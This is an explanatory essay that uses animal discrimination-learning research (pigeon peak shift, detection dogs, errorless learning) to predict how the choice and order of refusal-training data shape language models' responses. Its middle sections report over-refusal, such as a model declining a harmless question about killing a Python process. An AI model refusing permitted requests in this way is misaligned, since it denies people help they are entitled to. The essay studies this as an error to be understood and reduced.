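# What animal discrimination learning predicts about the ordering of alignment training data

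## What is discrimination learning, and what has it to do with training a language model?

Discrimination learning is learning to respond to one stimulus and not to another because only the first brings a reward. Psychologists have studied it for about a century in pigeons, rats, dogs, people and other animals, and much of their work concerns how the learner responds to stimuli that were not in its training. Developers of language models face a similar problem. They train a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and then the public sends it requests that look a little like both. In animals, the choice of training stimuli and their order change the response to new ones. If the same holds for language models, the animal experiments should help to predict how a model's refusals depend on its training examples and their order.

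### A dog, a drug and a flower

A dog trained to signal cocaine must respond to samples with impurities and origins it has never met, because no two batches smell exactly alike. It must also ignore snapdragons, which *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* (Moser, Bizo and Brown, 2019) notes give off methyl benzoate, the main odour compound of cocaine. The dog will miss drugs if it extends its training too little and give false alerts if it extends it too far. Both kinds of error can do serious harm. For explosives, *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* (Caldicott, Pike and colleagues, 2024) weighs the risk of an undetected device against closed events and people detained needlessly.

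In basic training, the trainer offers the dog a target odour alongside other odours, and gives it a toy or food only for responding to the target. Psychologists write S+ for a stimulus that the animal is rewarded for responding to, and S− for one that it isn't. Trainers choose some S− odours with care, such as plastic gloves and packaging, but according to Caldicott and colleagues they mostly pick the rest arbitrarily from household substances. That makes it hard to predict what the dog has learned.

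*Stimulus Control of Odorant Concentration* (DeChant, Bunker and Hall, 2021) describes an experiment in which four shelter dogs learned to signal a single odorant at a 0.01 dilution in air and to ignore clean air. The researchers then presented weaker concentrations without rewarding any response to them. The dogs signalled dilutions down to 0.0025 more often than clean air, and treated those at 0.001 or below like clean air. Next, the researchers made 0.0025 the S− (the stimulus to ignore), and within six sessions the dogs were telling it from the target with over 90% accuracy. But when clean air returned as the S−, the dogs went back to signalling 0.0025 about as often as before. They held back from it again only when the researchers kept it in the sessions as an S−. Four dogs is a small sample, but the result suggests that an animal's response to a stimulus depends partly on what it currently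 has to tell the target apart from.

### The generalization gradient

Researchers usually describe such behaviour with a generalization gradient, a curve showing how strongly a learner responds to new stimuli at increasing distance from the trained one. In the classic example, Guttman and Kalish in 1956 taught pigeons to peck a key lit with light of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. They then lit the key with each of 11 wavelengths between 490 and 610 nanometres, in random order, and counted the pecks. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* describes the resulting curve as close to a normal distribution centred on the S+. The pigeons pecked most at the trained colour and progressively less on either side. In a 1959 experiment by Hanson, a control group also trained only on the S+ produced the same symmetrical peak.

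The width of the curve measures generalization, so an animal that treats many neighbouring stimuli alike has a broader curve than one that draws fine distinctions. Moser and colleagues conclude that training on many different examples of a target tends to broaden the curve, while repeating a few examples many times tends to narrow it.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found much the same patterns across all these groups and across senses. An important exception is intensity. The response curve peaks close to the familiar stimulus along dimensions such as wavelength, where the amount of stimulation stays constant and only its arrangement changes, but along dimensions of intensity, such as loudness, it often keeps rising, so that animals respond more strongly to some new stimuli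 than to any they were trained on.

The exception matters for language models because harmfulness seems at least as much like an intensity as like a colour. Suppose a model refuses extreme requests more reliably than the moderately harmful ones in its training data. This might be peak shift, in which discrimination training moves the strongest response to a point beyond S+. It might equally be the ordinary increase in response with intensity, which doesn't require an S−.

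The horizontal axis of a gradient is also harder to define for prompts than for light, which can be ordered by wavelength. Studies of smell in dogs are a better guide here than studies of pigeons, because Caldicott and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed measure of how similar two odours smell, and that such a measure may not exist. Chemists can order odorants by the length of their carbon chains, but studies of dogs using that order have given conflicting results. Anyone who wants to draw a gradient for prompts has to choose a measure of distance first, and the shape of the curve will depend on that choice.

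### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. It learns that habit in alignment training. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference alignment.

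Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example responses. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good response, and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. This is training by imitation, and the examples show only the answers the model should give.

Preference training adds a contrast. Its unit is the preference pair, two responses to one prompt, of which a person or another model has marked one as preferred and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, learns from such pairs without building a separate model to score answers. It minimizes this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

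$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad r = \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

Here p_now is the probability that the model in training gives a response to the prompt. The probability p_start comes from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the end of SFT. Each response therefore has its own r, which is positive if the response has become more likely since training started and negative if it has become less likely. The function σ maps the difference between the two values of r, multiplied by β, to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in probability counts. When training starts, both values of r are zero, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred response rises relative to that of the rejected one.

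The preferred response can gain on the rejected one without becoming more likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two values of r. The loss drops by the same amount whether the preferred response doubles in probability while the rejected one halves, or the preferred response halves while the rejected one falls to an eighth of its original probability.

Reinforcement learning is the method closest to the dog's experience. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score usually comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the score can come from that check. The teaching slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* list the parts of a modern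 training process as instruction tuning (essentially SFT on instructions), preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

Refusal training can use any of these methods. It is defined by its examples, which pair harmful requests with responses that decline. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for instance, built training sets from 256 harmful queries. The responses gave a rationale, and in some variants some of them also included an explicit refusal statement. With SFT, the developer shows the model the refusals. With DPO, the refusal is the preferred response and a compliant answer is the rejected one. *PsychoSafe* (2026) observes that most refusal techniques treat safety as a matter of sorting requests into two classes. The comparison with discrimination learning is worth making because of this two-class approach, though critics may find the approach crude.

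### Matching the terms

A model that reliably refuses harmful prompts may simply be refusing everything. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) started a base model's response with a short apologetic opening, and the model then refused safe requests as well as unsafe ones, including a harmless question about stopping a Python process. Programmers commonly call this "killing" a process, and that word is only one feature of the request, roughly as methyl benzoate is only one component of a snapdragon's scent.

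Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers test for it with harmless prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous requests. The test queries in *Refuse without Refusal*, for example, contain words such as "drug", "steal" and "shoot". Many of these queries are borderline cases, meaning new requests that fall between the clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable examples used in training.

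If refusal is the response, a harmful prompt is the S+ and a harmless prompt is the S−. The plus sign marks the stimulus for which the response is rewarded, even when that stimulus is something bad, just as a bomb is the S+ for a dog trained to detect explosives. We could equally treat compliance as the response, which would reverse the roles.

| Animal experiment | Response is refusal | Response is compliance |
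|---|---|---|
| S+ | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
| S− | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt |
| Response to S− (false alert) | Over-refusal | Answering a harmful request |
| No response to S+ (miss) | Answering a harmful request | Over-refusal |
| Generalization gradient | Refusal rate at increasing distance from the harmful training prompts | Compliance rate at increasing distance from the harmless training prompts |

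The predicted effect of a dataset depends on whether we treat refusal or compliance as the response. Suppose the dataset contains only harmful requests and refusals. If refusal is the response, the model has trained on S+ alone, like Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, and refusal should spread in every direction to similar prompts, including harmless ones. If compliance is the response, every example is an S−, and the effect depends on how strongly the model already tended to comply. Refusal is the more natural choice for most purposes, because a model that has just been trained to be helpful answers nearly everything, and refusal is the behaviour the new data add. Still, an argument that works under only one of these choices should be treated with some suspicion.

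Two further parts of the comparison fit less well. In many animal experiments, the animal earns nothing for holding back from S−, whereas a developer normally trains the model to answer harmless prompts helpfully just as firmly as to refuse harmful ones. The procedure of DeChant and colleagues is closer to model training, since their dogs got treats for correctly ignoring an odour as well as for signalling one. In DPO, the prompt is the same on both sides of the pair and the model learns to tell two answers apart, so the preferred answer takes the place of S+ and the rejected answer that of S−.

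### What "order" and "difficulty" mean

Researchers use the word "order" for at least three things. One is the sequence of examples within a single dataset, which a developer can shuffle or sort with the easy ones first. Dog trainers face the same decision when they teach several target odours. They usually finish one odour before starting the next, but Caldicott and colleagues report that rats and pet dogs generalized better when every session mixed all the targets.

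Order can also mean the sequence of training stages, such as SFT before preference training. The examples differ between stages, and usually the training method does too, so a difference in outcome may have nothing to do with the order of the stages. Detection dogs are also trained in stages, typically learning to discriminate first and to cope with variations of the target later.

Finally, developers can vary when a kind of data first appears in pretraining, for example by including harmful text from the beginning or only near the end. The closest parallel in animals is pre-exposure, in which the animal smells an odour before training without any reward. Its effects are hard to predict, because long exposure sometimes makes an animal more sensitive to the odour and sometimes less. The parallel is also loose, because a model in pretraining is already learning to predict the text it sees.

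"Difficulty" has two meanings, and confusing them is a more serious mistake. In animal research, a hard discrimination is usually one in which S+ and S− are similar. Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues (2024) varied difficulty this way with human participants in *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*. They used 21 colours running from green to blue, with the S+ in the middle and the S− six steps away for the easy group, four for the medium group and two for the hard group. The experimenter sets this kind of difficulty before anyone responds.

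Work on language models more often defines difficulty by the learner's errors. Gao and colleagues measure it in two ways. The first is a preference pair's learned step, the training step after which a model that wasn't trained on that pair reliably favours the preferred answer. The second, validation loss, takes less compute. They train a model on half of the data and calculate the DPO loss on each pair in the other half. The two measures ranked examples similarly, with correlations of about 0.92 to 0.93 in four models, and models learned the examples in much the same order across training runs. Difficulty measured this way is therefore stable enough to be useful, but it still depends on the learner. In their experiments, larger models could benefit from harder examples than smaller models could.

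The two kinds of difficulty often occur together. Lee and colleagues had to recruit extra people for their hard group because more of them failed to learn the discrimination. But one kind can occur without the other. A model may fail to identify the correct answer to an organic chemistry question even when the two options look nothing alike. It may also easily distinguish two prompts that differ by a single word, if that word is "poison". Findings about similar stimuli therefore apply to a dataset sorted by loss only if the high-loss examples are also the ones near the boundary, which needs to be checked.

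Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the whole comparison. Such a test would train copies of one model on the same harmful and harmless prompts, varying only their similarity and order, and then measure refusal on a graded series of new prompts that extends beyond the training examples in both directions. The evidence has to come instead from animal and human experiments, which measure gradients carefully, and from a separate literature of language-model experiments, which vary the training data but typically report refusal on one set of safe prompts and one set of unsafe ones. Applying the animal and human results to language models gives a prediction that can fail even if both sets of experiments are sound.

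## Why does learning to tell two stimuli apart shift the response to a third?

A pigeon that has learned to peck at one colour (S+) and not at a similar one (S−) often pecks most at a third colour that it never saw in training, on the side of S+ away from S−. This effect, called peak shift, matters to anyone choosing training examples because adding an S− changes the response to stimuli that the training didn't include.

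### What Hanson found

In 1959 Hanson rewarded five groups of pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres (S+). The control group saw only that light and produced the usual symmetrical response curve. Each of the other four groups also saw a second light (S−), at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, for which pecking earned nothing. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* recounts that these four groups pecked most at a wavelength shorter than 550 nanometres, on the side away from S−. The closer S− had been to S+, the further the peak moved.

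*Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) reports that the birds trained with S− at 560 nanometres strongly preferred 540 nanometres to the 550 that had earned them food. Their pecking dropped sharply at 530 and below, so their preferred colour had moved and they hadn't simply learned that shorter wavelengths are better.

The preference for the new stimulus can be large. In another pigeon experiment, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, every bird pecked most at a colour on the far side of S+. One group had learned by autoshaping, in which food follows the light whether or not the bird pecks. Those birds pecked 33% to 80% faster at their preferred new colour than at the training colours.

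Researchers have since found peak shift in chickens, goldfish, guinea pigs, horses, monkeys and rats, and with stimuli as different as line angles and positions in space. They have also replicated the effect of closeness. Lee and colleagues cite a 1962 replication by Thomas, who also found narrower gradients after harder discriminations. Weinberg (1973) trained rats with a sound of 14 clicks per second as the S+, then added an S− of 18, 36 or 72 clicks per second, or silence. The shift was larger when the S− was closer to the S+.

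Sometimes the peak stays at S+, but there is more responding on the side away from S− than on the side toward it. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018), in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, call this an area shift and describe it as more common than a peak shift. An experimenter who checks only whether some new stimulus draws more responding than S+ will therefore miss many cases in which S− has changed the response.

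### Spence's explanation

Kenneth Spence published an explanation in 1937, two decades before Hanson reported the effect. He proposed that training with S+ creates a tendency to respond, which spreads to similar stimuli and forms an excitatory gradient. Training with S− creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way and forms an inhibitory gradient. The animal's response to any stimulus then depends on the excitation minus the inhibition at that stimulus.

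A small calculation shows why this moves the peak. Put S+ at 0 on some dimension and S− at a distance d to its right. Let both gradients be bell-shaped (Gaussian) with a width, or standard deviation, of 1, and make the inhibitory one 0.6 times as high as the excitatory one. The net tendency to respond at point x is

$$R(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - 0.6\,e^{-(x-d)^2/2}$$

With S− at a distance of 1, this gives the following values.

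| Position of stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Net tendency to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| −0.35 (the peak) | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0 (S+) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1 (S−) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The peak lies at about −0.35. Near the top of the excitatory gradient, that gradient is almost flat while the inhibitory gradient is steep, so moving slightly to the left of S+ reduces excitation very little but reduces inhibition a good deal. Further to the left, excitation falls faster than inhibition and responding declines, as it did in Hanson's birds at 530 nanometres.

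If S− is at a distance of 2 instead, little of its inhibition reaches S+. The peak moves only to about −0.13, and the net tendency there is 0.93 compared with 0.92 at S+, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real animals. This matches Hanson's finding that a distant S− produces a smaller shift.

A closer S− gives a larger shift only up to a point. In this example, the shift is greatest when S− is about 0.6 from S+. It shrinks as S− comes closer because the two gradients then nearly coincide, so subtracting one from the other mainly lowers the whole curve. Hanson evidently didn't reach that point, since his largest shift came from his closest S−, 5 nanometres from S+.

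The example also assumes that the two gradients are equally wide, which real ones aren't. Staddon's chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance* describes an experiment in which one group of pigeons had a vertical line as the S+ and a blank key as the S−, and another group had the reverse. When the experimenters tilted the line, pecking fell in the first group and rose less steeply in the second, which suggests that inhibition spreads more widely than excitation. If we make the inhibitory gradient 1.5 times as wide in the calculation, the peak moves to about −0.24 with S− at 1 and −0.20 with S− at 2. The peak still shifts away from S−, but the size of the shift depends much less on the distance to S−.

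Spence's sum is better at predicting where the response will be strongest than how strong it will be. It implies that adding an S− should weaken the response to S+, from 1.00 to 0.64 in the example. But Staddon describes a 1961 experiment by Reynolds in which pigeons pecked faster at S+ after pecking at the other colour stopped earning food, even though the reward for S+ hadn't changed. Psychologists call this behavioural contrast. Staddon attributes it to competition for time, because a bird that can do other things during S− has less need to do them during S+.

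If the two gradients are fixed, their difference is the same whether the animal met S− before S+, after it or mixed in with it. In this account, order can matter only by changing the height or width of one of the gradients, for example by changing how many unrewarded responses the animal makes to S−. Predicting an effect of training order from peak shift therefore requires a further assumption about how order alters the gradients.

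Later theories replaced the two gradients with a learning process. In these theories, each stimulus activates many small elements spread along the dimension, and neighbouring stimuli activate many of the same ones. Reward strengthens the active elements and non-reward weakens them. Elements that S+ and S− both activate strongly are both strengthened and weakened, so the biggest gains go to elements that S+ activates much more than S− does. These lie slightly beyond S+, on the side away from S−, so the strongest response shifts in that direction. Like the gradient account, these models, which include simple artificial neural networks, predict a larger shift when S− is closer to S+.

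### Stimuli between S+ and S−

Peak shift concerns stimuli beyond S+, but Spence's account also predicts that responding falls steadily from S+ to S−. In the example, training on S− suppresses responding even halfway between the two, where the net tendency is 0.35, compared with 0.88 for an animal trained only on S+.

The response is also most sensitive to the balance between the two gradients in the middle. If further training raises the inhibitory gradient from 0.6 to 0.9 times the height of the excitatory one, the tendency to respond falls by less than a third at S+, from 0.64 to 0.45, but by three quarters at the midpoint, from 0.35 to 0.09. Two animals that respond to S+ at fairly similar rates could therefore respond very differently to an ambiguous stimulus.

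Animal welfare researchers regularly use judgment-bias tasks, in which an animal learns that one cue predicts something good, such as a large food reward, and another predicts something worse, such as no food, a mild shock or a plastic bag swaying in front of it. The researchers then present a third cue that lies between the two. If the animal reacts to it as it does to the good cue, they call the response optimistic and take it as a sign of a positive emotional state. If it reacts as it does to the bad cue, they call the response pessimistic.

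Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016) reviewed these tasks in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity* and warned that generalization gradients and peak shift may influence the responses whatever the animal's mood. For example, a treatment that slowed pigs' learning about the bad cue could leave them with weaker inhibition, so they would approach the middle cue more readily. A researcher could easily mistake this for optimism. Mood may well have an effect too. The review cites a study in which rats that "laughed" when tickled judged ambiguous cues more favourably than rats that didn't. But researchers can't separate the two explanations using only responses to the middle cue.

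The review suggests testing cues outside the range between S+ and S− as well, to show whether the peak has shifted. Even then, a shift on the S− side is hard to measure in tasks where the correct reaction to S− is to do nothing, because the animal hardly responds near S−. In Hanson's data, the low point of the curve also seems to move, but it is unclear whether it moves as far as the peak.

Repeated testing is also a problem because the intermediate cue may stop being ambiguous. Researchers often don't reward responses to it, so the animal may eventually learn that it belongs to a separate class with its own outcome.

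### When the shift disappears

With an S− on each side of S+, the inhibition is symmetrical and the shift should cancel out. In the example, adding a second S− at −1 narrows the curve and returns its peak to S+ at 0, but also lowers the net tendency there from 0.64 to 0.27.

In *When time matters*, Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay (2026) used this arrangement with 252 people. The S+ was an aqua rectangle that usually preceded a lightning bolt, and the two S− stimuli were rectangles, one slightly greener and one slightly bluer. They were studying the effect of a delay between signal and outcome, and used two S− stimuli because they expected this to make the curve symmetrical. The design also prevented people from using a rule such as "the greener the colour, the more likely the lightning", because one S− was greener than the S+. However, the experiment had no group with a single S− for comparison.

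Long training can also remove the shift. Yarczower and Curto, in *Stimulus Control in Pigeons After Extended Discriminative Training*, describe two experiments that Terrace reported in 1966. In one, pigeons showed a shifted peak and a lopsided curve after 15 sessions of discrimination training. After 60 sessions the peak was back at S+, but the curve was still lopsided. In the other experiment, the curve was neither shifted nor lopsided after 60 sessions.

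Spence's account can explain this in at least two ways. Both gradients may narrow as the animal learns exactly which stimuli matter, an idea that Yarczower and Curto attribute to Farthing and colleagues. Halving both widths in the example, with S− still at 1, reduces the shift from 0.35 to about 0.07. Alternatively, the inhibition may weaken. Yarczower and Curto trained pigeons with a green light as the S+ and a white line as the S−, then projected the line onto the green light and measured how much the line suppressed pecking. Compared with its effect on birds that had never seen it, the line's effect was clearest after a single session and appeared to weaken with further training.

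But the fading doesn't always happen. Terrace's birds responded less as training went on, but *Behavior Stability and Individual Differences in Pavlovian Extended Conditioning* notes that Hearst saw no such decline over 64 sessions. Yarczower and Curto list Hearst's work among the studies in which behavioural contrast and peak shift were still present. When other researchers extended training to 105–125 days, the decline in responding was temporary and differed from bird to bird. Peak shift is therefore best regarded as a common early effect of discrimination training that may or may not last.

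### People who use a rule

People can also notice how two stimuli differ and apply that difference to new ones. A person who decides that "bluer means shock" should expect a shock most strongly at the bluest colour available, even if it looks little like the S+. A learner that relies on similarity to the S+ should instead respond less and less toward such extremes, as Hanson's pigeons did.

Some human results contradict Spence's account. In *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, 24 students learned to press a button for one duration of a blue square and not for another. They were then tested on a series of 11 durations. When the tenth was the S+ and the eighth was the S−, Spence's account predicted a peak above 10, but the students' responses averaged 9.09, a shift from S+ toward S−. This result favours adaptation-level theory, in which people judge each stimulus against the average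 of all the stimuli they have encountered. Training on stimuli 8 and 10 gives an average of 9, and the person learns to respond to whatever is one step above the average. The test adds many shorter durations, which lower the average to about 7, so the preferred stimulus should move to about 8.

The students moved in that direction, but only about half as far as the theory predicted. Part of the movement may also come from how the researchers measured it. The series had only one duration above the tenth and nine below it, so any spread in the responses would pull their average down. The result was clearer in the study's second experiment, where peak shift disappeared when the researchers told another group to treat lines at different angles as the hands of a clock. People seem to lose the shift when they sort stimuli into categories instead of placing them along a continuum. Pigeons can do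 something similar. Spetch and Cheng trained them on durations in 1998 and found a step-like curve, with high responding to everything nearer S+ and low responding to everything nearer S−.

Human experiments also disagree about the effect of difficulty. Lee and colleagues list two studies in which a closer S− produced a larger shift, as in pigeons, and two that found the opposite. They ran their 2024 experiment, with its easy, medium and hard pairs of colours, to try to resolve this disagreement. They tested 222 students and analysed data from 157. Most of those excluded hadn't learned the discrimination. In training, the S+ led to an imaginary shock on 75% of trials and the S− never did. The students then rated the chance of a shock for every colour in the series, without feedback.

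The average curves shifted less after harder discriminations, the reverse of Hanson's result. Lee and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that sorted the students by the shape of their individual curves. It classed 69 as relying on similarity, with curves that rose and then fell, and 69 as relying on a rule, with curves that rose and stayed high. The other 19 appeared to be guessing. The average curve therefore combined two different ways of responding. The estimated share of rule users was 42% in the easy group and 66% in the hard group, perhaps because telling very similar colours apart forces people to attend to how they differ.

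The similarity users themselves produced the reversal, so the rule users had not hidden a pigeon-like pattern among them. The similarity users' peak lay about half a colour step beyond S+ in the easy group and about a quarter of a step towards S− in the hard group. Lee and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. They had also excluded more people from the hard group, keeping 52 of 92, but the curves had the same shape when they included everyone.

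Among the rule users, difficulty affected responses to colours between the two training colours but made little difference beyond them. When S− was closer to S+, these students placed the boundary between "shock" and "no shock" closer to S+. For a learner like this, choosing a nearby S− would change responses to borderline stimuli without producing an unusual preference for extreme ones.

Averaging people who use different strategies can also produce a peak shift that no individual shows. Suppose one person relies on similarity and rates the chance of an outcome at 80% for S+, 70% one step beyond it and 40% two steps beyond. Another uses a rule and rates the same three stimuli at 60%, 75% and 90%. Their average ratings are 70%, 72.5% and 65%. The average peaks one step beyond S+, but the first person's ratings peak at S+ and the second's peak two steps beyond it. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond found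 this pattern in two experiments, one of which used real shocks. The group curve shifted after training with S+ and S−, but when they divided people by the rule each had reported, they found one peaked curve and one rising curve. A shift in an average is therefore weak evidence that any single learner has shifted.

Still, people can show a shift that looks like the pigeons' when a rule is hard to find. Livesey and McLaren asked 32 people to sort two nearly identical greens by pressing a left or right key, and showed unrelated patterns between the colours to make direct comparison difficult. By the end of training, people were right only 67% of the time. The researchers then tested them repeatedly on 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue. In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps outside the training colours and fell towards the extremes. By the final third,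 it was highest at or near the extremes, as it would be if people were following a rule.

Participants got no feedback during the test. Livesey and McLaren argue that the wider range of colours made the relevant difference obvious, and people then adopted a rule. Their first experiment is weak evidence by itself, because 13 of the 32 participants had barely learned the discrimination and the main trends weren't statistically significant without them. The second is more convincing. The researchers excluded poor learners from the start and asked the remaining 74 people whether they had noticed how the training colours differed. Only those who hadn't noticed went from a shifted peak to a rule-like curve, while the others responded by rule from the beginning.

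People seem to retain what they have learned about the stimuli themselves after they find a rule. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, trained people to sort displays of coloured circles that differed in both hue and size, and told them to attend to one of the two. One group could use the resulting rule throughout the test, but for the other, half the test displays differed only in the feature they had been told to ignore, so the rule didn't apply. The first group's accuracy kept rising towards the extremes, while the second group showed a peak shift. Within the second group, the shape of the curve depended on whether the rule had worked on the previous trial. People had apparently learned about similarity and the rule together, and went back to using similarity when the rule became unreliable.

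## What changes when a discrimination is learned without mistakes?

In Spence's theory, the inhibition that pushes the peak away from S− builds up as the animal responds to S− without reward. But in 1963 the psychologist Herbert Terrace showed that pigeons can learn a discrimination while hardly ever pecking at S−. He varied when S− first appeared and how strong it was. Researchers could then ask whether animals that had learned the same discrimination in different ways also responded differently to other stimuli.

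### Terrace's procedure

Terrace's pigeons had to peck a key when it was red (S+) and leave it alone when it was green (S−). In conventional training, a pigeon first learns to peck the red key for food, and then the experimenter turns the key green at full brightness. The pigeon pecks the green key too, but gradually stops because those pecks bring no food.

Terrace instead introduced S− in the first training session, in a form that pigeons seldom peck. *Errorless learning in newborn chicks* (Robinson, Foster and Bridges, 1976) reports that the key initially went dark for five seconds. Terrace then slowly increased the brightness and duration of S− until it was a fully lit green key, shown for three minutes at a time. By then, only colour distinguished S− from S+. Psychologists call this gradual introduction fading.

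Early introduction and fading are separate changes, so Terrace compared four groups of birds. According to Krips (1971), *'Errorless' Discrimination Learning and Transfer in the Mentally Retarded*, some birds first saw S− in the first session and others only after weeks of training with S+. Within each of these groups, S− appeared at full strength immediately for some birds and gradually for others. Early introduction worked better than late, and gradual better than abrupt. Only early and gradual introduction together was reliable, and all 12 birds trained that way learned the discrimination without errors. Over 28 sessions, birds trained with the errorless procedure pecked at S− about 25 times on average, compared with more than 3,000 times for those trained conventionally.

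As these figures suggest, an animal can make some errors and still count as "errorless". Robinson and colleagues apply the term to any animal that responds to S− 40 times or fewer, a limit they take from Terrace and later researchers.

Other laboratories have had mixed success with fading. Robinson and colleagues note that only 9 of 61 pigeons met the standard in one later experiment, and that another researcher failed to produce errorless learning in monkeys. In their own experiment, they taught nine newly hatched chicks to peck a red key but not a green one. They faded in the green light for six of the chicks, and all six learned errorlessly. The other three saw it at full brightness from the start and pecked it more than five times as often.

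Robinson and colleagues chose newborn chicks to test an explanation of why fading works. An adult pigeon may already have learned, from a lifetime of looking for food, to stop responding when a promising stimulus disappears. So it stops pecking when the key goes dark, and the experimenter only has to preserve that habit while the light returns in a new colour. The chicks had almost no such history, so fading does not seem to require extensive experience of error. But they may have learned something about the dark key during the experiment, because it went dark after every reward while they were first learning to peck.

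### From colours to lines

An animal that behaves correctly during fading may not have learned the distinction the trainer intends. Krips describes an experiment by Moore and Goldiamond in which six children aged three to six saw a triangle and then had to choose which of three others was turned the same way. The experimenters first lit only the correct triangle, then brightened the other two in 17 steps. Even children who had been guessing chose correctly as soon as fading began. But a child could do this by picking the brightest triangle without noticing which way it pointed. Only correct choices at equal brightness show that the child has learned about orientation.

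In another 1963 paper, Terrace used fading to move a discrimination from one feature to another. Pigeons that could already tell red from green saw a vertical line on the red key and a horizontal line on the green key. He then faded out the colours until only the lines remained. The birds kept pecking the vertical line and ignoring the horizontal one. When he made the change abruptly, they made errors.

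These errors also seemed to affect what the birds already knew. According to Krips, pigeons that had learned the colours without errors but then made errors with the lines were permanently impaired on the colour discrimination, as measured by how quickly they responded. If this is generally true, a badly managed second stage of training can damage a discrimination that the first stage taught well.

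Krips looked for similar effects in 29 children with moderate intellectual disabilities, none of whom could read. The task was to choose a drawing of a man over a drawing of a dog. Ten children saw both drawings at full brightness throughout. For the other 19, the dog was faded in, becoming brighter in four stages over 100 trials. More children in the fading group learned the discrimination, but fading also seemed to produce more errors, the opposite of what Krips had expected.

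Twelve of the children in the fading group then moved on to the printed words "man" and "dog". For six of them, the drawings faded out as the words faded in. The other six switched abruptly, and more of them failed. This is weak evidence for fading, because the children who switched gradually had also learned the drawings faster. When Krips tested the drawings again, the abrupt switch had done no detectable harm, whereas Terrace had found permanent damage in pigeons. With only six children in each group, though, Krips could have missed a modest effect.

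### Terrace's explanation of the missing peak shift

In 1964, Terrace trained pigeons to peck at one colour and not at another, some with errors and some without, and then tested them on a range of colours. The birds that had made errors showed a peak shift, and the errorless birds didn't. Both groups had learned the discrimination, so learning it couldn't by itself explain the shift.

Terrace concluded that S− becomes unpleasant when an animal repeatedly responds to it without reward. In this account, a bird that has pecked at S− thousands of times comes to avoid it, and the avoidance spreads to similar colours and shifts the peak of responding away from S−. A bird that learned without errors has not had this experience, so S− remains neutral. Terrace also expected behavioural contrast, the speeding up of pecking at S+, only in birds that had made errors.

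*An Experimental Study of By-products of Successive Discrimination Learning in the Pigeon* (Damron, 1974) reviews several kinds of evidence for this view. Pigeons trained conventionally often flapped their wings or turned away from the key during S−, but Terrace saw no such behaviour in errorless birds. When he gave both groups tranquillizers, only the birds that had learned with errors started pecking at S− again. Terrace argued that the drug had made S− less unpleasant, so these birds no longer had a reason not to peck.

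Other experiments gave pigeons a second key that briefly switched S− off, and all the birds learned to use it. Terrace showed that they pecked this key only when doing so removed S−, so they weren't just pecking out of frustration or because they liked seeing the display change. They continued even when each break required five pecks.

Grusec tested the link to peak shift more directly in 1968. He trained one group of pigeons conventionally and another with Terrace's fading procedure, then measured their responses to a range of colours. Damron reports a large shift in the conventional group and a negligible one in the errorless group. Grusec then continued training, but gave half of each group electric shocks during S−, regardless of what the birds did. When he tested them again, the shocked errorless birds showed a substantial peak shift, and the shocked conventional birds showed a larger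 shift than before. The birds that weren't shocked responded much as before.

Grusec's experiment shows that making S− unpleasant is enough to shift the peak, but not that errors work in the same way. Spence would also have expected shocks to increase inhibition around S−, and his account doesn't require S− to be unpleasant in any other sense. The result from the errorless birds that weren't shocked is probably more useful, because they continued to see S− without reward yet showed almost no shift.

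### Errors or lost rewards?

If errors make S− unpleasant, animals that make more errors should try harder to escape it. Rilling, Kramer and Richards tested this in 1973 with four groups of pigeons. They introduced S− early or late and abruptly or gradually, and gave every bird an escape key. Damron reports a correlation of only 0.06 between pecks at S− and escapes from it, which is practically no relationship. Terrace couldn't find a clear relationship either, and suggested that birds might differ in how well they tolerate frustration. That could be true, but unless researchers measure tolerance separately, it could explain almost any result.

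A competing explanation is that S− becomes unpleasant because it signals a loss of food. The two causes are hard to separate, since in ordinary training a pigeon pecks less at S− because it has lost the food. Terrace tried to separate them by still giving food during one stimulus, but only when the birds pecked slowly. He found peak shift and behavioural contrast in birds that had at first pecked fast. Damron objects that these birds must have made many unrewarded pecks before they slowed down, so they also lost food.

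Two experiments from 1972, one by Halliday and Boakes and one by Wilkie, avoided this problem by giving pigeons free food during one stimulus. The birds pecked less because they no longer had to work for food, but they lost none of it, and neither experiment produced behavioural contrast. This counts against Terrace's view that a fall in responding is enough to cause contrast, although it is not direct evidence about peak shift.

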